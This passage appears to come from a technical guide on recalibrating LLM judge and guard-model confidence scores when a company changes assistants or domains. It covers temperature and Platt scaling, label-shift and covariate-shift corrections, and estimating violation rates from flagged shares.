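Afrin and Shihab measured how well a map fitted on one subject works on another. Two small generators, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, each answered 40 questions in each of eight domains: maths, multiple-choice knowledge, reading comprehension, two kinds of yes/no question, summarizing, coding, and questions about common misconceptions. Thirteen judges gave a probability that each answer they rated was correct. Eight open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters rated both generators' answers. Four newer open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and Claude Sonnet 4.5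 rated only Qwen's.

A transfer applies a map fitted for one judge in one domain to the same judge in another domain. The eight domains give 56 ordered pairs, and the study has 1,176 transfers. Each source map used 24 labels. In the target domain, 16 labels were available for refitting, and the other 24 were used to test the result. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which the corrected scores had a worse Brier score than the raw ones. The table covers the eight smaller judges, with 448 transfers for each generator.

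| Map and labels | Change in Brier score, Qwen | Harm rate, Qwen | Change in Brier score, Llama | Harm rate, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, source domain | −0.147 | 0.13 | −0.143 | 0.08 |
| Platt, source domain | −0.052 | 0.34 | −0.058 | 0.24 |
| Beta, source domain | −0.046 | 0.34 | −0.051 | 0.25 |
| Isotonic, source domain | −0.078 | 0.33 | −0.113 | 0.22 |
| Temperature, all domains except the target | −0.163 | 0.17 | −0.152 | 0.09 |
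| Temperature, 16 target labels | −0.171 | 0.09 | −0.155 | 0.05 |
| Platt, 16 target labels | −0.136 | 0.12 | −0.102 | 0.11 |

Fitting on sixteen labels from the target domain did slightly better than fitting on 168 from the other seven (source) domains, and it did harm about half as often. But the confidence intervals are wide. For Qwen, the interval for the improvement was 0.097 to 0.254 with target temperature and 0.081 to 0.231 with source temperature, so the difference could be noise. The advantage of temperature scaling over Platt scaling is more certain. When Afrin and Shihab divided the questions in ten different ways, source temperature always improved Qwen's Brier score by at least 0.125, while source Platt never improved it by more than 0.060.

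Platt scaling did worse because b encodes the source's base rate. In about a fifth of the source fits, the multiplier a fell almost to zero, so the map gave every answer nearly the same probability, roughly the share of correct answers in the source. If 90% of answers are correct in the source but only 20% are in the target, the map assigns about 0.90 to every answer and its Brier score in the target is about 0.65. A temperature map doesn't encode a base rate, so it can't fail this way.

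Temperature scaling also looked good partly because the raw scores were so bad. Their average Brier score for Qwen was 0.414, while a judge that answered 0.50 every time would get 0.25. Correction brought the average down to 0.267 with source temperature, 0.251 with pooled temperature and 0.243 with target temperature, so only target temperature beat a constant 0.50, and only barely. Many of the judges' scores were probably 0 or 1, since the average log loss fell by 3.87 and a wrong answer scored 0.90 has a log loss of only 2.3. A large temperature moves such scores close to 0.50. The fitting limits allowed T to reach 55, which brings a score of 1 down to 0.56.

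Scores near 0.50 would be much worse for a compliance judge. If 5% of replies break the rule, always answering 0.50 gives a Brier score of 0.25, while always answering 0.05 gives 0.0475. So although the study gives good reason to distrust a b fitted on different outputs, it doesn't show that temperature scaling is the best choice when violations are rare.

The stronger judges started from better scores and had more to lose:

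| Judges | Raw Brier score | Change with source Platt | Change with 16-label target Platt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight smaller open models | 0.414 | −0.052 | −0.136 |
| Four newer open models | 0.299 | +0.018 | −0.118 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.232 | +0.052 | −0.052 |

For the four newer models, reusing a Platt map made the scores worse in 55% of transfers. Sixteen target labels still helped, and for Claude they never made the scores worse, although that result covers only eight domains. A company using a recent model as its judge should expect less from recalibration than the averages for small judges suggest, and should be more cautious about reusing an old map without testing it.

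Several features of the study limit what it can show about compliance. Each domain has only 40 items, and 24 test items are too few to measure one judge's calibration in one domain with any precision. The target-fitted maps don't depend on the source, so the 448 transfers for each generator give only 64 distinct results for these maps. The judges rated whether answers were correct with a reference answer available, which a compliance judge doesn't have. Automatic rules assigned the labels. For the summaries, a small Qwen model determined 65% of the labels, and a stricter word-overlap rule agreed with only 32.5% of the final set.

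The study also never fitted a map on one generator and tested it on the other. When Afrin and Shihab repeated the whole experiment with Llama's answers, they used Llama for both fitting and testing. The repeat shows that the ranking of methods doesn't depend on one generator. The letting company's problem is a change of generator while the subject stays the same, and the study didn't measure how much error that causes.

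### The accuracy gap as a warning sign

Afrin and Shihab found that a larger gap between the generator's accuracy in the source and in the target was only weakly correlated with worse results from source-fitted Platt scaling. The correlation was 0.25 for Qwen, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and 0.09 for Llama. A company therefore may not be able to predict trouble from this gap, which for compliance is the change in the base rate of violations.

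The algebra explains part of this weakness. If a map was right on average in the source, its calibration error in the target is at least

change in base rate − change in average corrected score,

with both changes taken as positive numbers. Suppose violations fall from 20% to 5% of replies and the average corrected score falls from 0.20 to 0.08. The gap is 15 percentage points, but the scores have followed the violations most of the way down, and the formula guarantees an error of only 3 points. If the scores hadn't moved at all, it would guarantee 15. A gap of zero guarantees nothing, since errors at high and low scores can cancel.

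Noise explains another part of the weak relationship. Each accuracy came from 16 labels, so the difference between two of them can have a standard error of up to 18 percentage points. A larger sample might reveal a stronger relationship. Using the same labels to calculate both the gap and the test result makes the gap look more useful than it is. For Qwen, this raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.44.

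For both generators, the raw scores' Brier score on the 16 target labels better predicted how well the corrected scores would do. But a company that has those 16 labels can refit the map instead.

### Why the rejection certificate detects so little

Afrin and Shihab turned the formula above into a certificate for rejecting a map when its target calibration error must exceed a tolerance. The certificate subtracts the change in the average score, any average error in the source, and a margin for sampling error from the measured gap. The margin makes the result valid at the 95% level for all six candidate maps at once, whatever the distribution of the scores.

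That margin is very large. With n labels in the source and n in the target, it is

6 × √(6.33 / 2n).

With 16 labels in each domain, the margin is 2.7. The gap can never exceed 1, so the certificate can't reject anything, and it rejected none of the study's real transfers. With 1,024 labels in each domain, the margin is still 0.33, so the gap would have to exceed the other deductions by 0.43 for the certificate to reject a map at a tolerance of 0.10. On simulated populations where nearly every map had an error above the tolerance, the certificate rejected 2.3% of the bad maps with 512 labels and 12.8% with 1,024.

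Much of this weakness comes from comparing the target with the source. Once the company has target labels, it can instead compare them with the corrected scores of the same replies, as the mean-residual test does. Under the same cautious assumptions, this needs a margin of only 0.11 with 1,024 labels. The certificate's failure therefore isn't evidence that labels are useless for detecting a bad map.

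### Temperatures borrowed from another benchmark

Tests on guard models are closer to compliance judging. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each of nine guards on XSTest, a benchmark of 450 requests that includes safe ones with dangerous-sounding words, and applied it unchanged to other benchmarks. On four benchmarks of responses, average ECE fell for eight of the guards, but the mean across all nine fell only from 21.3% to 19.8%. MD-Judge's ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5% because its original scores weren't overconfident and the temperature made them less extreme.

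The gains were also uneven. For Llama-Guard2, ECE on the HarmBench responses fell from 24.9% to 14.1%. On the WildGuardMix responses, the borrowed temperature made six of the nine guards worse. Liu and colleagues then refitted three guards on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's own training set:

| Guard model | ECE on responses, uncorrected | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from 100 WildGuardMix examples |
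|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama-Guard2 | 12.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

This agrees with the results on answer correctness. A hundred labels from the target setting improved calibration for all three guards, while 450 from a different setting made it worse for two of them. But even after refitting, the calibration errors are around 10%. A single temperature can't correct a bias towards "safe" or "unsafe", or errors that differ between generators. With the XSTest temperature, Llama-Guard's ECE on jailbreak responses from Solar fell only from 49.4% to 46.9%.

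In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) measured models' confidence in their own answers to maths problems and applied calibration maps fitted on one model to another. An isotonic map fitted on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to easier problems left Qwen3-4B's calibration on the same problems almost unchanged. The reverse transfer raised Llama's ECE from 0.166 to about 0.62. On harder problems, transfer in either direction improved calibration. Qwen's raw confidence on the easier problems was almost always close to 1, so its map was probably fitted on very few examples at the lower confidence levels that Llama produced.

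That experiment changed both the model supplying the answers and the model supplying the confidence. A compliance judge stays the same when the assistant changes, so its maps should transfer better than the ones in the experiment. Even so, the results show that successful transfer in one direction is weak evidence that transfer will work in the other. A company that moves from assistant A to assistant B and finds the old map still works shouldn't assume that a map fitted on B would have worked on A.

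### Training the judge instead of correcting its scores

A recalibration map changes how a judge's scores are interpreted, not the judge itself. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) instead trained guard models to react less to wording. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a 98% probability of being safe and gave another polite refusal 41%. The scores of a guard this sensitive to wording can shift when a new assistant writes in a different style.

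The training needs no human labels. A language model rewrites each response in several ways, and the guard scores all the versions. A common target is set from those scores, and the guard is then trained to score every version closer to it. If a few versions look much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile of the safety scores, so that the outliers don't pull the other scores up. If a few look much less safe, it is the 75th percentile. Otherwise it is the 40th. With a plain average as the target, the guards became more consistent partly by rating everything safer, and their accuracy fell.

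The table gives ECE on BeaverTails, a benchmark of responses with human safety labels.

| Guard model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Paraphrase training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 28.7% | 18.1% | 18.6% | 12.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 25.6% | 17.4% | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 4.7% | 5.6% | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 8.7% | 8.7% | 13.0% | 4.5% |
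| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.4% | 32.2% | 42.8% | 22.0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 48.4% | 38.5% | 44.4% | 23.7% |

For the Llama guards, the training reduced ECE about as much as temperature scaling did, and combining the two reduced it further. But the training can worsen the calibration of a judge that is already well calibrated. In Pinneri and Louizos's own figures, ECE nearly doubled for the smaller Granite guard and rose by half for the larger, although they write that these guards kept their good calibration. The best temperatures for the trained Granite guards were 0.75 and 0.57, so the training had made them underconfident.

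The temperature column may understate what temperature scaling can do, because four of the six untrained guards ended up at T = 5, the highest value the search allowed. ShieldGemma was right about only 48% of the responses, and temperature scaling could not change its verdicts at the 0.50 cut-off because no temperature moves a score across 0.50. A guard that leans so heavily in one direction needs an offset term, b.

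A company's rule may also depend on small differences in wording that paraphrasing removes. "Tenants can apply to the small claims court" is general information, but "you can apply to the small claims court" might not be. One of the study's paraphrases of "Don't let anyone in" was "Prevent any unauthorized access", which has a different meaning. Training a compliance judge to score such pairs alike would make it miss violations. The method also requires access to the judge's weights, and it creates a new judge, whose calibration the company has to check from scratch.

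### Choosing a map by the number of labels

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested how many labels each map needs when the fitting and test data are alike. The model, Laya, makes several types of decision and gives a confidence for each. Temperature scaling needed 10 labels per decision type to cut Laya's average calibration error by more than 35%, while Platt scaling needed 20 and isotonic regression 80. With more labels, temperature scaling improved little, from an ECE of 0.089 at 10 labels to 0.078 at 320. Platt scaling overtook it at 40 labels and reached 0.046 at 320.

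These counts are too low when violations are rare. At a base rate of 5%, 40 random labels contain two violations on average, and 13% of such samples contain none, in which case Platt scaling pushes every corrected score towards zero. Ma and colleagues similarly found that recalibration needed fewer examples on the harder set of maths problems, where the model made more mistakes. They suggest choosing examples to include more errors.

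A company can label extra high-scoring replies if the fit weights them by their share of traffic, as in the audit. But adding replies because the judge got them wrong makes the judge look less accurate at those scores than it is, so the map will overcorrect.

Even 16 labels leave a lot of uncertainty about a temperature. Suppose the judge gives only two scores, 0.90 and 0.10, and 75% of its verdicts are right, so 0.90 should become 0.75. In six samples out of seven, between 10 and 14 of the 16 verdicts will be right, and the fitted map will turn 0.90 into a score between 0.63 and 0.88. That may be a big improvement on 0.90, but the company shouldn't tell a regulator that the new score is accurate to within a few points.

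With only a few dozen labels, a company can also keep the old map and add one constant to its log-odds. This is Platt scaling with the slope a fixed at 1. Like temperature scaling, it fits a single number, but it corrects the base rate instead of overconfidence. In the earlier audit, the company expected 12 violations in 100 replies and the lawyers found 21. If all 100 replies had a corrected score of 0.12, the constant would be 0.67, which turns 0.12 into 0.21 and 0.95 into 0.97. Scores adjusted this way stay below 1, whereas adding 0.09 to the scores themselves pushed some above 1.

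If the audit shows that scores are too high or too low throughout, the constant is the better repair. Temperature scaling is better if high scores are too high and low scores are too low. Afrin and Shihab didn't test the constant on its own, so their results don't show which works better when the assistant changes.

Once the sample includes a few dozen violations, Platt scaling can fit both the slope and the intercept. Beta calibration and isotonic regression make sense only if there are several hundred labels and the errors have a shape that Platt scaling misses. A penalty can make these more flexible maps safer to use. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) fits beta calibration with a penalty that grows as the map changes the scores more, so a few odd labels can't bend the curve very far.

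Li's results aren't a reliable guide to how well this works, though. The study combined the votes of many judges choosing between two answers. One panel was right 74% of the time but had a log loss of 0.016 after recalibration, which requires almost perfect predictions. An increasing map can't improve the ranking of the answers, so it could produce that loss only if the panel already ranked them almost perfectly or nearly all the correct labels were the same.

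### Testing the new map

The labels used to fit the map can't show whether it works. With several hundred labels, the company can set some aside for testing. With 100, it can use the same five-part split as Landesberg and Narayan, then refit the map on all 100 for use. If it tries several maps and keeps the one with the best result, that result will be slightly too good, because it is partly due to luck. To get an unbiased estimate of how well the chosen map works, the company needs labels that it didn't use to fit or choose it.

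The new map should be compared with the raw scores, the old map and a constant equal to the violation rate, using the Brier score or log loss rather than ECE. The constant is needed because recalibration can look better than it is. The recalibrated scores of Afrin and Shihab's small judges looked like a large improvement until they were compared with always answering 0.50.

### Resetting the threshold

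Refitting changes the meaning of any threshold the company already uses. Suppose it blocks replies with a raw score above 0.80 and then applies temperature scaling with T = 2. A raw score of 0.80 becomes 0.67, and a raw score of 0.94 becomes 0.80. If the company leaves the threshold at 0.80, it will no longer block replies with raw scores between 0.80 and 0.94. To block the same replies as before, it has to rescale the threshold to 0.67 as well.

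Blocking the same replies may no longer be the right policy, however. Calibrated scores let the company work out a threshold from the costs of its mistakes:

threshold = cost of blocking a compliant reply / (that cost + cost of sending a violation).

If sending a violation is four times as bad as blocking a compliant reply, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.20. With T = 2, this corresponds to a raw score of 0.06, so the company would block far more replies than before. It should count them before it switches, because an error in the map at low scores would affect a large part of the traffic.

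Afrin and Shihab found that recalibration can make decisions worse when the threshold stays fixed. Their rule accepted an answer if the judge's score was at least 0.50 and otherwise abstained, which counted as a loss of 0.5. With raw scores, the rule accepted 74% of answers and had an average loss of 0.507. After Platt scaling fitted on the other domains, it accepted only 37%, and the average loss rose to 0.728. Both results were worse than abstaining every time, which would have given an average loss of 0.5.

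The figures are hard to reconcile with a threshold of 0.50. That threshold is right for calibrated scores if the penalty is 1 for accepting a wrong answer and 0.5 for abstaining. With those penalties, accepting 37% of answers and abstaining on the rest would give an average penalty of at most 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.69, even if every accepted answer were wrong. Either the penalty for a wrong answer was more than 1, in which case the threshold should have been higher, or one of the published numbers is wrong.

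The fall in the number of accepted answers is still a useful warning, because a borrowed map can push many scores across a threshold at once. The letting company can check for this using labels it didn't use for fitting. It would count the violations it would send and the compliant replies it would block, both under the old map and threshold and under the new ones. It can skip this count only with temperature scaling and a threshold of 0.50, because every decision then stays the same.

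## Adjusting the scores without new labels

Suppose the letting company has thousands of replies from its new assistant, all scored by the judge, but the lawyers have no time to label any. Several methods adjust the scores using only these replies and the old labels. Each relies on an assumption about how violations relate to replies in the target, and no method can guarantee calibration without one.

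Afrin and Shihab prove this by comparing two possible worlds. In both, the new assistant always gives the same borderline reply, which always gets the same score. In one world the lawyers would call it a violation 25% of the time, and in the other 75% of the time. The old labels, the new replies and the scores are identical in both worlds, so any method must return the same corrected score, q. Its error is the distance from q to 0.25 in one world and to 0.75 in the other. Setting q to 0.50 gives an error of 0.25 in both worlds, and any other value gives a larger error in one of them. Collecting more unlabelled replies wouldn't help, because they would also be the same in both worlds.

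The proof rules out a guarantee, but a method can still give the right answer if its assumption holds.

### If only the base rate has changed

Under label shift, violations become rarer or more common but look the same as before. If the company knew the new base rate, it could correct every score with the log-odds formula given earlier. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) shows how to estimate the new base rate from the scores themselves, using expectation-maximisation.

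The method starts from the old base rate and repeats two steps. It corrects every target score for the current estimate of the base rate, then takes the average corrected score as the next estimate. Written with probabilities instead of log-odds, the correction for a score s is

corrected score = r × s / (r × s + u × (1 − s)),

where r is the estimated base rate divided by the old one, and u is the same ratio for the share of compliant replies.

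Suppose the judge gives only two scores, 0.80 and 0.05, and is calibrated on the old assistant, where 20% of replies are violations. Of 10,000 replies from the new assistant, 875 score 0.80 and 9,125 score 0.05. In the first round r and u are both 1, so the scores do not change. Their average is 0.0875 × 0.80 + 0.9125 × 0.05 = 0.116, which becomes the new estimate.

In the second round, r = 0.116 / 0.20 = 0.58 and u = 0.884 / 0.80 = 1.11. A score of 0.80 becomes 0.68, a score of 0.05 becomes 0.027, and the average falls to 0.084.

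| Round | Base rate going in | 0.80 becomes | 0.05 becomes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 0.80 | 0.050 | 11.6% |
| 2 | 11.6% | 0.68 | 0.027 | 8.4% |
| 3 | 8.4% | 0.59 | 0.019 | 6.9% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 0.46 | 0.011 | 5.1% |
| Limit | 5.0% | 0.46 | 0.011 | 5.0% |

The estimate settles at 5%, the base rate that makes the observed scores most probable. Saerens and colleagues warned that the method might get stuck at a base rate that was better only than nearby values. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) proved that this can't happen in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*.

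The estimate can still be off by several percentage points. Saerens and colleagues trained classifiers on samples that were half positive and applied them to samples with other base rates. On simulated data with a true rate of 10%, the estimates averaged 14.7%. On three medical datasets with a true rate of 20%, the estimates were 18.0%, 24.6% and 24.8%. Correcting the scores raised accuracy on all three, by 0.7 to 8.9 percentage points. But for a company whose true violation rate is 5%, an overestimate of almost five points would make the estimate nearly twice the true rate.

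The method also needs scores that were calibrated on the source. Later work rarely mentions this requirement, according to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026). *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment* (Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani, 2020) tested the method on a large collection of texts. The method improved the scores only when there were very few classes and the classifier was calibrated, and otherwise tended to make them worse. A compliance judge has only two classes, but its raw scores are often badly calibrated.

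The company should therefore fit a recalibration map on the old labels before running the method. Alexandari and colleagues found that temperature scaling often wasn't enough, because the average score could still differ from the base rate. Maps with an added constant, such as Platt scaling, worked better. The constant encodes the base rate in the old data, which is a problem when a company reuses the map unchanged. This method, however, then replaces that base rate.

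They also recommend starting from the average corrected score on the old replies, even if it differs from the share of violations in the old labels. Suppose 20% of the old replies are violations, but the average corrected score across all the old replies is 0.26. If the new replies are just like the old ones, a company that starts from 20% will estimate 26% violations after one round, although the share hasn't changed.

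### The same scores with four times as many violations

The calculation above is right if 500 of the 10,000 new replies are violations and 400 of those score 0.80, the same share as before. But suppose there are still 2,000 violations, and the new assistant words its advice so indirectly that only 500 of them score 0.80, along with 375 compliant replies. The judge's scores are the same in both cases, so the method still estimates 5%. It lowers the score of 0.05 to 0.011, although 16% of the replies with that score are violations. The company would expect 500 violations with the correction and 1,156 without it, so the correction moves the estimate further from the true total of 2,000.

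*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) defends the label-shift assumption for judges by arguing that evaluators usually use the same judge and prompt for both sets of outputs. Even then, the violations can change. When Eiras and colleagues rewrote harmful responses as stories, the HarmBench judge missed three times as many of them, with the same prompt and labels.

Saerens and colleagues also provide a statistical test of whether the base rate has changed, so that a company doesn't correct scores needlessly. In their simulations it gave the right answer every time. But the test also uses only the scores, so it would indicate a changed base rate whether violations had become rarer or only subtler. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) estimates the calibration error itself from unlabelled data, but it also assumes that only the base rate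 has changed, so it can't distinguish between these cases either.

### If the mix of replies has changed

Under covariate shift, the old labels are still right, but the old sample has too many of some kinds of reply and too few of others. Importance weighting corrects this by counting each old reply w times, where w is how common that kind of reply is in the target divided by how common it is in the source.

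Among the replies scored 0.60 in the earlier example, 40% of those about deposits and 80% of those about evictions were violations. Evictions then rose from half of these replies to nine in ten. Each old deposit reply therefore gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and each old eviction reply gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. If the lawyers labelled 50 of each, the weighted number of violations is 20 × 0.2 + 40 × 1.8 = 76 out of a total weight of 100. This gives a corrected score of 0.76, which is right for the new mix, without any new labels.

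Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, use this to fit temperature or Platt scaling. The usual fit minimises average log loss on the source, but the company wants low loss on the target. The average loss on the target is the sum, over every reply x and label y, of

P_target(x) × P(y given x) × loss(x, y).

P(y given x) needs no subscript because covariate shift leaves it unchanged. Multiplying and dividing by P_source(x) turns the sum into

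P_source(x) × w(x) × P(y given x) × loss(x, y), with w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x).

This is the weighted average loss on the source, which the company can compute from its old labels. The map that minimises it is therefore also the best map for the target.

Nobody knows how probable a whole reply is in the source or the target, so a classifier estimates the ratio. The company trains the classifier to tell new replies from old ones, which requires no compliance labels. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier gives a reply a probability c of being new, the reply's weight is c / (1 − c). In the example, c is 0.64 for eviction replies, so their weight is 0.64 / 0.36 = 1.8. If the sets differ in size, the company multiplies each weight by the number of old replies divided by the number of new ones.

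Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. A common way to measure this is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 100² / 164 ≈ 61, so the 100 old labels give about as much precision as 61 equally weighted ones.

The identity also requires every kind of reply in the target to occur in the source. If the classifier uses the full text, hardly any old replies will resemble the new assistant's. If it uses only the topic, the covariate-shift assumption fails as soon as the new assistant handles a topic differently. Pampari and Ermon use learned features that make the source and target look alike. This helps with overlap but could discard the difference that matters, such as a misused disclaimer.

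When only the assistant has changed, weights based on tenants' questions do not help. The same tenants ask the same questions, so every weight is close to 1, even if the assistant now breaks the rule in a new way.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan weighted each logged response by how much likelier the new system was to write it than the old one. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the data to over 80%. But the weighted estimates put pairs of systems in the right order only 47% of the time, about as often as guessing would. For systems that differed meaningfully from the old one, only 19% to 49% of the logged responses were of a kind typical of the new system. The effective sample size can be high even when the log has few or no responses typical of the new system, because it only measures whether a few responses dominate the average.

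### Testing a judge on an empty reply

Contextual calibration needs neither labels nor target replies. It gives the judge a blank in place of the text and treats any departure from 50% as bias. It then divides the probability of each verdict by that verdict's probability on the blank and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the judge gives a blank reply a score of 0.40, meaning a 40% probability of "violation". A reply scored 0.60 then gets 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5 for "violation" and 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67 for "compliant", so its corrected score is 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.67) = 0.69. On the log-odds scale, this correction subtracts the same amount from every score.

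Liu and colleagues tried this on nine guard models. The table shows each model's probability of "safe" when both the request and the response were blank, and its average ECE on four response benchmarks.

| Guard model | "Safe" on a blank | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 73.1% | 22.7% | 19.1% |
| Llama-Guard2 | 99.2% | 23.2% | 30.2% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 98.8% | 24.0% | 30.6% |
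| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 29.4% | 26.1% | 19.0% |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 53.1% | 19.4% | 20.0% |
| HarmBench-Llama | 98.8% | 28.0% | 38.4% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 91.7% | 17.8% | 26.5% |
| MD-Judge | 89.3% | 11.4% | 33.3% |
| WildGuard | 77.7% | 18.8% | 20.8% |

Calibration got worse for seven of the nine guards. It got much worse, by 6.6 to 21.9 percentage points, for the five that gave a blank response the highest probability of being safe. Liu and colleagues suggest that the method can't estimate a guard's bias accurately when there is both a request and a response to judge. A simpler problem is that a blank response really is safe. Llama-Guard2 correctly gives it a 99.2% probability of being safe, but the method treats that score as bias and pushes every other score towards "unsafe". A response with a 10% probability of being harmful would end up at 93%.

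The method did better on user requests, where average ECE fell for five of the six guards tested. But the results depended heavily on the benchmark. For Llama-Guard2, ECE fell from 30.3% to 14.8% on HarmBench's requests, all of which are harmful, but rose from 13.7% to 39.4% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which includes many harmless texts. Pushing scores towards "unsafe" helps when nearly every text is unsafe, so it is unlikely to help with a letting company's replies, which are nearly all safe.

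Batch calibration, a variant, replaces the blank input's score with the average score over a batch of unlabelled target outputs. In effect, this assumes that violations and compliant outputs are about equally common. If the average score is 0.05, the method moves a reply that scores 0.05 to 0.50. In Liu and colleagues' tests, batch calibration lowered average ECE on responses for five of the nine guards, by less than 3 points each, and raised it for the other four.

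Scoring a blank reply is still an easy way to check the judge itself. A blank reply can't give legal advice, so a judge that scores it 0.40 has a problem the company should look into.

### Control experiments with known shifts

If one of these methods fails on real data, either its assumption was false or the estimation went wrong. To tell these apart, Afrin and Shihab built artificial shifts from the recorded scores of 12 judges, so they knew exactly how source and target differed. The table gives the Brier score on the target. For the middle column, they estimated the correction using only unlabelled target data, with expectation-maximisation for label shift and importance weighting in the other rows. For the last column, they used the true weights or base rates.

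| Change from source to target | Platt scaling alone | Estimated correction | True correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, designed to need weighting | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real change of domain | 0.362 | 0.362 | unknown |

In the first row, answers with low scores were correct 75% of the time and answers with high scores only 25% of the time. Platt scaling can't fit a falling curve, so its fit is a compromise. The source had mostly high scores and the target mostly low ones, so the weights made the fit favour the low scores. This shows that the weighting software works, although a Brier score of 0.256 is still slightly worse than answering 0.50 every time.

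Weighting did not help under the mild shift because the ordinary map already fitted well enough. Under label shift, expectation-maximisation achieved about a third of the improvement possible with the true base rates. Under conditional shift, no method helped, as the theory predicts.

Weighting changed nothing on the real transfers between domains, such as from maths to summarising. The classifier typically separated source questions from target questions perfectly (AUROC 1.0). It scored nearly all the source questions as equally unlike the target, so their weights were almost equal and the effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. Afrin and Shihab conclude that the texts barely overlapped, at least as their classifier represented them, and that this result is not evidence of conditional shift.

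A perfect AUROC here is weaker evidence of poor overlap than it would be on new texts, because the classifier learned from only about 40 questions at a time and the weights were for some of those same questions. When there are many more distinct words than texts, a classifier can separate almost any two small samples, even from the same domain. Poor overlap is still a reasonable interpretation, since maths problems and summaries share little vocabulary.

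On the real transfers, the label-shift correction was the only method that gave a worse average Brier score than the raw scores, by 0.023 for Qwen's answers and 0.043 for Llama's, though both confidence intervals include zero. Its harm rate was 0.49 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Afrin and Shihab infer that a real change of domain isn't label shift.

They may well be right, but the experiment also failed to meet the method's other requirements. It estimated each base rate from just 16 target scores, compared with 2,000 in the artificial tests, and it started from Platt maps that often gave nearly the same score to every answer. With such maps, all 16 scores can fall slightly above the source's base rate, and the method's estimate of the new base rate then rises to 100%. A company with thousands of replies and a well-fitted map would avoid that problem, but it would still have to show that its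 violations look the same as before.

### Unlabelled signals that should prompt an audit

Unlabelled data is still useful for deciding when to ask the lawyers for labels. It can't replace those labels, because any statistic the company computes from replies and scores alone would be the same in both of Afrin and Shihab's worlds.

The easiest signals to watch are the histogram of scores and the flag rate, the share of replies above the threshold. If the judge flags 20% of 2,000 replies a day, chance alone gives the daily rate a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points, so a fall to 15% is a real change. In the two-score example, the flag rate fell from 20% to 8.75%. The assistant may be breaking the rules less often, or the judge may be missing more violations, and only labels can show which. A larger change doesn't reliably mean a larger error either. In Afrin and Shihab's study,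 the distance between the source and target histograms had no clear relationship with the error of the recalibrated scores.

Disagreement between two judges sets a minimum for their combined error rate, because when they give opposite verdicts on a reply, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 12% of replies, their error rates add up to at least 12%, so at least one judge is wrong on 6% of replies or more. A company that runs a second judge on a sample of traffic can compare the disagreement rate before and after a change of assistant.

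When the two judges agree, they may still both be wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1% of the total), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If disagreement rises, the company should audit soon and label extra replies on which the judges differ, weighting them to correct for the oversampling. It also needs to label some replies on which the judges agree, because errors they share appear only there.

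## Estimating violation rates when several models share one calibration set

To report to a regulator or choose between two assistants, the letting company needs the share of replies that break the rule rather than a probability for each reply. As noted earlier, the share the judge flags can be nearly three times the true share, so the company has to correct it for the judge's errors.

### From the flagged share to the violation rate

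If v is the violation rate, then

flagged share = v × sensitivity + (1 − v) × (1 − specificity).

The first term is the violations the judge catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for v gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

v = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The denominator is Youden's J. Suppose the judge flags 12% of the new assistant's replies, and on the old assistant's labelled replies it had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is 0.07 / 0.85 = 8.2%. But if the judge's specificity on the new assistant is really 0.90, the rate is 0.02 / 0.80 = 2.5%. Out of 10,000 replies, the two cases look like this:

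| | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 824 | 250 |
| Violations the judge flags | 741 | 225 |
| Compliant replies the judge flags | 459 | 975 |
| All flagged replies | 1,200 | 1,200 |

An error in the sensitivity changes the estimate much less. If the sensitivity is really 0.80 and the specificity is still 0.95, the rate is 9.3%. Specificity matters more here because nearly all the replies are compliant, so a small increase in the false alarm rate adds many flags. At a specificity of 0.88, false alarms alone would account for all 1,200 flags.

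The company also has to allow for error in its estimates of sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the variance of the corrected rate as

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − v)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/c + v² × Se(1 − Se)/k] / J²,

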